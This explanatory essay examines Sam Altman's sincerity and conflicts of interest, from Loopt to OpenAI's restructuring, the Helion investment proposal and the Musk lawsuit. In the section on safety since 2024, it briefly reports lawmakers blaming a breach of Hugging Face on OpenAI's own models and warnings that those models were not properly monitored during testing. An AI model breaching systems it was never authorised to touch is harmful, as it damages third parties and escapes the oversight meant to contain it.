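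The Loopt precedent is weak evidence that Altman is insincere about AI, because many of Loopt's safeguards were real. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, had advised Loopt on its policy of demanding a warrant before it gave the government anyone's location. Google later adopted the same policy for its own service. Loopt also overwrote each old location when a new one came in, so it had no history to hand over. Knapp openly told Congress that privacy was "an important foundation for our future business growth and success," but this commercial motive didn't make the safeguards any less real.

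The approach was not entirely Altman's either. According to Pedro Doria's wiki, Mark Jacobstein, an older executive whom Sequoia brought in, helped shape the idea of consulting likely opponents early, and lawyers at Sprint, a carrier Loopt depended on, pressed for some of the restrictions.

But Altman's assurances could be more comforting than Loopt's written terms. He stressed that Loopt did not sell customers' information to advertisers. The Christian Science Monitor contrasted this with the company's privacy policy, which allowed it to disclose personal and location data to other businesses "in order to serve relevant advertisements." Both statements could be true if Loopt shared the data without charging for it, though few users would have guessed that from what Altman said. Loopt had also moved away from helping users find strangers, partly to satisfy the carriers, but by 2009 it was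 offering Loopt Mix, which helped users meet strangers if they opted in.

What Altman said about AI before he had any to sell is better evidence of his sincerity. Haggstrom (2025), in *On Sam Altman*, recalls his remark from before OpenAI that AI would "most likely lead to the end of the world," with great companies created in the meantime. In early 2015 Altman published essays calling superhuman machine intelligence a grave threat and asking for regulation. These statements came years before ChatGPT, so he is unlikely to have invented the fear to market it. Still, the fear already had a valuable audience in Elon Musk. Tim Wu, in a *New York Times* review that W. W. Norton quotes, reads Hagey's book as showing how Altman turned "Musk’s paranoia into enormous sums of money."

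Haggstrom, a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk, also observes that Altman became very quiet about extinction after November 2023. He asks whether Altman had learned something reassuring or had just realized that such talk was bad for business, and complains that Hagey's book does not answer. The change does look suspicious if talk of extinction had stopped being useful to Altman, but he had also just survived a firing and might have grown more guarded for other reasons.

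Altman may also mean something different by safety. Hagey told TWiT that Altman once defined it as a world that is better off with AI than without it. By that definition, a product could cause a great deal of harm and still be safe if it did more good. Someone who holds this view can sincerely call a release safe when a more cautious colleague, such as Amodei, would call it premature.

Loopt therefore shows that Altman's willingness to discuss danger is poor evidence of caution, since he had learned in his early twenties that such talk could win over carriers and privacy groups. It does not show that he was lying about his fears. Outsiders could also check Loopt's promises much more easily than OpenAI's. A privacy group could read the policy and a worried user could switch the app off, whereas even OpenAI's directors struggled to find out what the joint safety board had approved.

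### Where the book departs from the profile

Hagey's book repeats the profile's outline, including the safety researchers' departure to found Anthropic, but puts more of the blame on Altman's conduct. In the profile, his difficulty was that OpenAI needed money, which brought pressure to release products. The book also describes colleagues who could not rely on what he told them, including some at a company unconnected with AI.

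The Optimist also complicates the story of OpenAI's idealistic beginnings. According to Pedro Doria's wiki, Graham later suggested that OpenAI became a nonprofit partly because Altman was still running Y Combinator, and the investor Michael Moritz thought running a nonprofit was foreign to Altman's nature. The researchers who joined did fear commercial control of AGI. But if Altman chose the nonprofit partly for convenience, his turn to investors in 2019 was less of a change in his beliefs than the profile made it seem.

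The book is kinder when it explains Altman's behavior. The Economist says Hagey "explains away" some of it as dislike of conflict and a habit of moving fast that is common in Silicon Valley. Transformer is more specific, saying she is "sometimes too quick to give Altman the last word." It cites the scandal over OpenAI's exit agreements, under which departing employees who refused to promise not to criticize the company risked losing equity they had already earned. Hao treats Altman's response to that scandal as another lie. A biographer who talks with her subject at length will naturally have more of his explanations to print, and readers should allow for that.

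### Reviews

Most critics admired the reporting. Shakeel Hashim of *Transformer* preferred the book to Hao's because it had a tighter focus and linked Altman's early fibs to his conduct at OpenAI. *The Economist* thought Altman's personality was vivid enough to keep the story moving. In *The Guardian*, James Ball saw the book as a reminder that the development of AI is "a profoundly human" story. The publisher quotes only the word "compelling" from Ben Wallace-Wells's review in *The New Yorker*.

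The dissenting reviewers thought they learned too little about Altman himself. Haggstrom found him "opaque and distant" throughout and the Loopt chapters shallow. He wrote that people who had followed AI closely would learn little from the later chapters. The Free Beacon's Ian Haworth agreed with Altman that a biography was premature. He also mocked Ball's suggestion that Altman, being "short, slight, Jewish and gay," was not a typical tech founder, and named several founders who share one or more of those traits. Haworth's complaint about timing is partly fair for a biography of a 40-year-old, but the Loopt material was worth collecting while the people involved could still be interviewed.

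### *Empire of AI* and the independence of the sources

Hao's *Empire of AI* came out on the same day as Hagey's book. Hao had also worked for The Wall Street Journal, as Reformed Journal's *The Rules Don’t Apply. We’re Not a Typical Company* (2026) mentions, but she did not write the profile. OpenAI refused to cooperate with her. She is much more hostile to the company, and compares AI laboratories to colonial empires. The Economist and Transformer both think such comparisons go too far. Hao has admitted that her book overstated a Chilean data center's water use by a factor of a thousand. That was a bad mistake, but it has no bearing on her reporting about Altman.

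Transformer found that Hao corroborates nearly everything in *The Optimist* and often adds to it. Hao writes that Altman lied "so habitually" that he sometimes did not appear to believe his own words. I'd Rather Be Writing's *Book review of 'Empire of AI'* reports that none of the more than 90 people Hao asked could say definitively what Altman believed.

Hao writes in *Gods and Demons* (2025), a chapter of her book, that Amodei objected to Altman's "lack of transparency on the Microsoft deal." The profile had reported that Altman showed staff the contract and held meetings about it. He could have done this and still misled Amodei about particular terms, but the two accounts give quite different impressions of how open he was. The same chapter describes how the split with Anthropic's founders led more and more people worried about AI catastrophe to see Altman "in the worst light possible."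 Some of them thought he was twisting their own safety research into commercial products. These critics may still be right, but their accounts are not fully independent, because they shared a grievance and talked to one another.

Hagey's agreement with the profile is weak confirmation, because she co-wrote it and could use the same notes and contacts. Hao's agreement is stronger evidence, but both writers covered a small group of executives and directors and seem to have relied largely on the same people. If both drew on Murati's account, the two books don't independently confirm it.

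The Loopt complaints are more independent of the fight over OpenAI, since they came from people who had worked with Altman long before OpenAI existed. But Hagey was collecting these memories for a book published after OpenAI's board had made the phrase "not consistently candid" famous, which may have influenced how former colleagues recalled old irritations. The witnesses at Musk's trial gave stronger evidence than anything in either book, because they testified under oath and opposing lawyers questioned them, but they mostly described OpenAI. The evidence about Loopt and Y Combinator is still mainly what former colleagues told reporters.

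## What has become of the profit limits, the safety promises and Altman's investments?

OpenAI abolished its profit caps in October 2025 and has since prepared to sell shares to the public. Altman still owns no OpenAI shares directly. But by the end of 2025 he held more than $2 billion in other companies that had done business with OpenAI, and he reportedly proposed that it invest about $500 million in the largest of those holdings.

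### The end of the profit caps

In the restructuring, OpenAI's for-profit arm became a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. Investors and employees received ordinary shares with no limit on returns. Fortune (2025) put the stake of the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, at $130 billion, which was about 26% of the company at its valuation of about $500 billion. It put Microsoft's stake at 27%, which left 47% for employees and other investors. The Foundation kept the power to appoint the company's directors.

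Microsoft gained a lot from the change. Under the terms Kahn described in 2023, its profits would have been capped at $92 billion. When the restructuring was complete, its 27% stake was worth about $135 billion on paper, and that value can keep rising.

Whether the nonprofit gained depends on how much money OpenAI eventually makes. Under the old terms it might have waited decades for a meaningful payment, whereas it now owns 26% of the company. But if OpenAI captured the $100 trillion that Altman once suggested, that stake would bring in $26 trillion, far less than the caps would have left for the nonprofit. The Foundation will also receive more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years, which could make up part of the difference.

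Altman defends the result by pointing to the nonprofit's size. When Musk accused him of stealing a nonprofit, he replied that Musk had left OpenAI "for dead" and that its nonprofit should end up the largest in history, according to Fortune. He told the court in May 2026 that he did not believe he could have raised $200 billion for a nonprofit through philanthropy. That is surely true, but a rich charity can still have little control over the company it owns. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported that Altman was chief executive of both the Foundation and the company. Musk's lead lawyer, Steven Molo, asked whether he would fire himself if he stepped out of line. "I have no present intent of doing so," Altman said. In practice the other directors would decide, and they know that after the board fired Altman in 2023, he returned within days and most of its members lost their seats.

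On 8 June 2026 OpenAI announced that it had confidentially filed for a stock-market listing. CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* gave OpenAI's valuation as $852 billion and quoted its warning that the listing "may be a while." In September Altman ruled out a listing in 2026. *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year* (Ma, 2026) quotes him as saying that, given everything happening with safety, this would be "an ill-advised moment to go public." Safety may not have been the only reason, since *The New York Times* had reported in June that OpenAI was leaning toward a delay, partly because shares in Musk's SpaceX had jumped after their debut and then tumbled.

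Altman has also promised that OpenAI will put its mission first once it has public shareholders. When asked what would happen if the company missed its profit targets and the share price fell, he said, "Then it falls. Maybe it falls a lot," according to The Next Web's *Sam Altman says OpenAI will put its mission before its share price* (2026). He added that OpenAI was willing to grow its revenue more slowly than it could. Its spending commitments may make that difficult. The Information reported from the confidential filing that OpenAI had promised to buy $665 billion of chips, energy and data-center capacity, according to Wallstreetcn's *奥特曼私人提款机曝光，OpenAI埋6650亿暗雷* (2026), a sensational but detailed Chinese summary.

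### Safety and speed since 2024

Leike, the safety researcher who had warned the old board about product and revenue, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products." Lawmakers made much the same complaint in the autumn of 2026. *Twenty House Democrats press OpenAI over fired safety researchers* (Constantin, 2026) describes their letter to Altman about a breach of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, which they blamed on OpenAI's own models. Citing *The New York Times*, they wrote that two employees had warned executives months earlier that OpenAI was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests, and that the executives had answered that the tests needed to move fast so the models could ship on time. The lawmakers also objected to the firing of three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who had exchanged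 disappearing messages with a researcher at an outside safety group. OpenAI said it had fired them for breaking its rules on sensitive information, not for raising concerns, and they said they had never shared confidential information with outsiders. Outsiders can't judge this dispute without seeing the messages. In OpenAI's favor, it has paused training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, and in August Altman admitted to "some missteps" in an interview with *TIME*, as ThePrint's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is slowing down* (2026) reported. The pause is a bigger sacrifice than the admission, but it came only after the breach, and in 2020 Amodei had asked for slower releases so that OpenAI could find such problems first.

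### "No equity in OpenAI"

On 16 May 2023, less than seven weeks after the profile, Altman told a Senate subcommittee that he had no equity in OpenAI and did the job because he loved it. He did not mention the indirect interest that Jin and Hagey had reported. At the 2026 trial, Molo challenged him about the omission, and Altman confirmed that he had an indirect interest through Y Combinator, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026). That interest is probably the venture-fund stake he had called "immaterial" in 2023.

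His Senate answer was accurate if "equity" means shares in his own name, which is how many people would use the word. But a senator asking about his motives would also have wanted to know about the other interest. In October 2026 Altman called that interest a "tiny, tiny sliver of exposure," again without giving a figure. Even a 0.01% holding would be worth about $85 million at OpenAI's latest valuation, a large sum for most people, though perhaps not for Altman.

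Altman legally owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, a venture fund that OpenAI launched in 2021 to back young AI companies with money from Microsoft and other outside investors. OpenAI said that the arrangement was temporary, meant to get the fund started quickly, and that he had no financial interest in the fund. In March 2024 he transferred control to Ian Hathaway, one of the fund's partners. If OpenAI's account is right, the fund gave Altman influence over startups but no profit from them. Toner's complaint that he had not told the board about his ownership would still stand.

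Altman gave up a fortune by taking no shares in OpenAI. His co-founder Brockman revealed at the trial that he held a stake worth about $30 billion, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Altman's choice to take no shares is the best evidence that he did not run OpenAI to get rich from its stock.

In the October 2026 interview, Altman said he wished he had just taken the stock. He called having no equity a "big trust-destroying thing," because most people do not think that way. When the interviewer asked whether he did the job for power, Altman said that "would be closer to true," and then spoke of having the most interesting and impactful job in the world.

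### Altman's other companies

Jin and Hagey kept reporting on Altman's money after the profile. *The Opaque Investment Empire Making OpenAI's Sam Altman Rich* (Jin, Dotan and Hagey, 2024) valued the holdings he controlled at $2.8 billion or more. By his own estimate, he and his funds had invested in more than 400 companies. He had borrowed from JPMorgan Chase to put hundreds of millions of dollars more into startups. A growing number of these companies were doing business with OpenAI, which put Altman on both sides of the deals.

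In May 2024 OpenAI agreed to pay for content from Reddit, a discussion site in which Altman and entities he controlled owned a 7.6% stake. Reddit's shares rose 10% on the news, which added $69 million to the value of that stake. OpenAI said at the time that Altman had not led the talks. At the trial Molo accused him of spearheading them. Altman answered that other people had been in the room and that the board was to approve any final terms. According to GeekWire, he also said that the deal had come out of mediation under a legal threat, and that the board had asked him to take part because he had the most context. Even if he did not lead the talks, he was an important participant in them while he owned part of Reddit.

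Molo also showed the court a list of nine companies that Altman had invested in and that had done business with OpenAI. Reuters' *OpenAI chief Altman has over $2 billion stake in companies* (2026) reported that his holdings at the end of 2025 included $1.7 billion in the fusion company Helion, $633 million in the payments company Stripe, and $258 million in Retro Biosciences. He had sold his Reddit shares by then.

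The total makes the problem look more widespread than it was, because Helion alone accounted for about two-thirds of it. Cerebras, a chip maker, had a $10 billion computing deal with OpenAI, but Altman's stake in the company was worth only $3.2 million. According to Wallstreetcn, the Journal reported in a further investigation in June 2026 that this stake had since grown more than sixfold in value. That would make it worth about $20 million, a small part of a fortune that Forbes put at $4 billion. The Journal also counted at least ten companies in his portfolio that had made deals with OpenAI or were discussing them.

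### The Helion proposal

The profile described Helion as one of the causes Altman cared about outside OpenAI. Altman testified in 2026 that he had asked OpenAI's board in late 2022 to explore working with Helion, and had vouched for it as a good deal. When he made the request, he was chairman of Helion's board and one of its biggest backers.

In April 2026 Jin and another Journal reporter, Kate Clark, reported Altman's recent proposal that OpenAI contribute about $500 million to a Helion funding round of up to $1 billion, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman's outside bets raise fresh conflict questions as OpenAI nears IPO* (2026). Helion was running low on cash and had fallen behind on its promises to demonstrate a breakthrough. The deal would have valued the company at about $35 billion, up from $5.4 billion in January 2025.

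Altman confirmed in court that he owned roughly a third of Helion. His stake was worth about $1.65 billion at the $5.4 billion valuation, or just under 31% of the company. At a $35 billion valuation, the same shares would have been worth about $10.7 billion on paper, a gain of about $9 billion, before any dilution from the new shares. OpenAI would have received less than 1.5% of Helion for its $500 million.

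Altman could therefore have a very strong financial interest in an OpenAI decision without owning any of the company. Giving him shares would not have solved the problem. If he had owned 10% of OpenAI and the company had lost its whole investment in Helion, his share of the loss would have been about $50 million, against a possible gain of $9 billion. To address such conflicts, boards of public companies typically pay executives in stock and restrict their outside investments, according to Business Today. In the Helion case, the restrictions would have mattered much more than the stock.

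None of this shows why Altman made the proposal. He had backed Helion for about a decade, starting long before OpenAI needed this much power, and he testified that he spent "a huge percentage" of his time at OpenAI securing energy and computing. He may have thought the proposal would benefit both companies. The $9 billion was also only a paper gain in a company with no revenue, and it depended on other investors agreeing to the same price.

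The valuation Altman reportedly proposed is harder to defend than the idea of OpenAI investing in Helion. After OpenAI declined to invest, Helion (2026) announced in June that it had raised $465 million at a valuation of $15.5 billion, less than half the proposed figure. Thrive Capital, which led the round, is an OpenAI investor with close ties to Altman, so even the lower valuation did not come from an investor independent of him. OpenAI's backing might have made Helion more valuable, which could justify part of the difference. The Journal estimated that Altman's stake was still worth at least $4.1 billion at the lower valuation.

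OpenAI did agree to a deal giving it the right to buy up to 50 gigawatts of power from Helion by 2035. Outlook Business' *Sam Altman Steps Down from Helion Energy Board* reported that the companies had discussed guaranteeing OpenAI 12.5% of Helion's output, starting with 5 gigawatts by 2030. If 50 gigawatts were 12.5% of the total, Helion would be producing 400 gigawatts in 2035, not far below the average electricity use of the United States. No company has yet shown that fusion can produce commercially viable power, and Altman testified that OpenAI had never received any from Helion. The agreement may cost OpenAI little if the power never arrives, but it has already helped Helion, which has cited the contract to prospective investors.

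### How far recusal goes

Altman's main answer to concerns about his conflicts of interest is recusal, which means stepping out of decisions in which one has a personal interest. He told the court that he had fully disclosed his conflicts and recused himself where appropriate. He said he had not signed the 2024 power agreement between OpenAI and Helion and was "recused from it on both sides." When Molo asked what the recusal meant in practice, Altman said it covered "the decision to proceed and the final approval of terms."

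That leaves out the beginning of a deal, when someone has to suggest it and persuade colleagues to consider it, as Altman reportedly did for Helion. Employees who reviewed the investment doubted that Helion's technology would work, and some avoided an internal channel about it because they feared their messages might end up in court. They knew what their chief executive wanted, whether or not he voted. OpenAI turned the investment down despite his support.

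Recusal at OpenAI also could not cover Altman's dealings with its investors. While SoftBank, the Japanese investment group, was finalizing a $40 billion investment in OpenAI, Altman asked it to back Helion too. SoftBank's chief executive, Masayoshi Son, handled the Helion deal personally, which surprised some of his staff. SoftBank may have liked Helion on its merits, but it also had a reason to please Altman while it was trying to close the OpenAI deal.

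Altman left Helion's board in March 2026. A Helion spokesperson told GeekWire that he did so to let Helion and OpenAI explore future partnerships, and that he had recused himself from a potential deal. He no longer has a director's duty to Helion, which could have conflicted with his duty to OpenAI, but he kept his shares and so still has a financial interest in any deal.

OpenAI's chairman, Bret Taylor, said in 2024 that Altman had "consistently followed policies and been transparent about his investments." The board that took over after the 2023 crisis created an audit committee to review conflicts and strengthened its rules, but it never published the details, so Taylor's assurance is hard to test. His statement could be true even if the rules let Altman propose the Helion investment, as long as he did not approve it.

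Altman's dealings with Stoke Space, a rocket maker, raised similar questions. His family office had invested in the company, and in the summer of 2025 he approached it about OpenAI buying it or taking a controlling stake. People close to OpenAI later said the talks were no longer active.

### The official inquiries and the Musk verdict

On 8 May 2026 James Comer, the Republican chairman of the House Oversight Committee, wrote to Altman that the committee was investigating whether people used nonprofits' money to inflate the value of startups. He cited the Helion proposal and asked Altman to provide, by 22 May, a briefing on OpenAI's audit committee and its conflict-of-interest policies since 2015. He also raised Brockman's stakes in two startups that Altman had backed and in Altman's family fund. Brockman's stake in the fund may give him some of the same conflict as Altman if he handles a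 decision from which Altman has recused himself.

Four days later, ten Republican attorneys general asked the Securities and Exchange Commission to scrutinize OpenAI's documents before any listing. They came from Alabama, Arkansas, Florida, Idaho, Iowa, Louisiana, Montana, Nebraska, Oklahoma and West Virginia, and wrote that Altman's conduct "raises serious legal questions." The commission declined to comment. Comer relied on articles in the Journal and by Reuters, and both he and the attorneys general asked for information or scrutiny rather than reporting findings, so neither letter is independent evidence against Altman.

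Musk's lawsuit went further than any other challenge, but it ended without resolving the underlying question. He accused Altman and Brockman of breaching a charitable trust and unjustly enriching themselves by turning a charity into a business. He asked the court to undo the 2025 restructuring, remove both men from their posts, and award OpenAI's charitable arm damages that Reuters put at $150 billion. OpenAI replied that it had never promised to remain a nonprofit forever, and that Musk was trying to hurt a competitor after failing to gain control of it. Musk testified that he had donated about $38 million, less than the $100 million Semafor reported in 2023.

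On 18 May, after two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors found that Musk had sued too late. The jury was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its verdict and dismissed his claims. The Decoder (2026) reported that, in her view, substantial evidence supported the verdict. Because the case was decided on the time limit, the verdict did not settle whether Altman had engaged in self-dealing or done anything else wrong. Musk called the result a "calendar technicality" and, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*, said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit.
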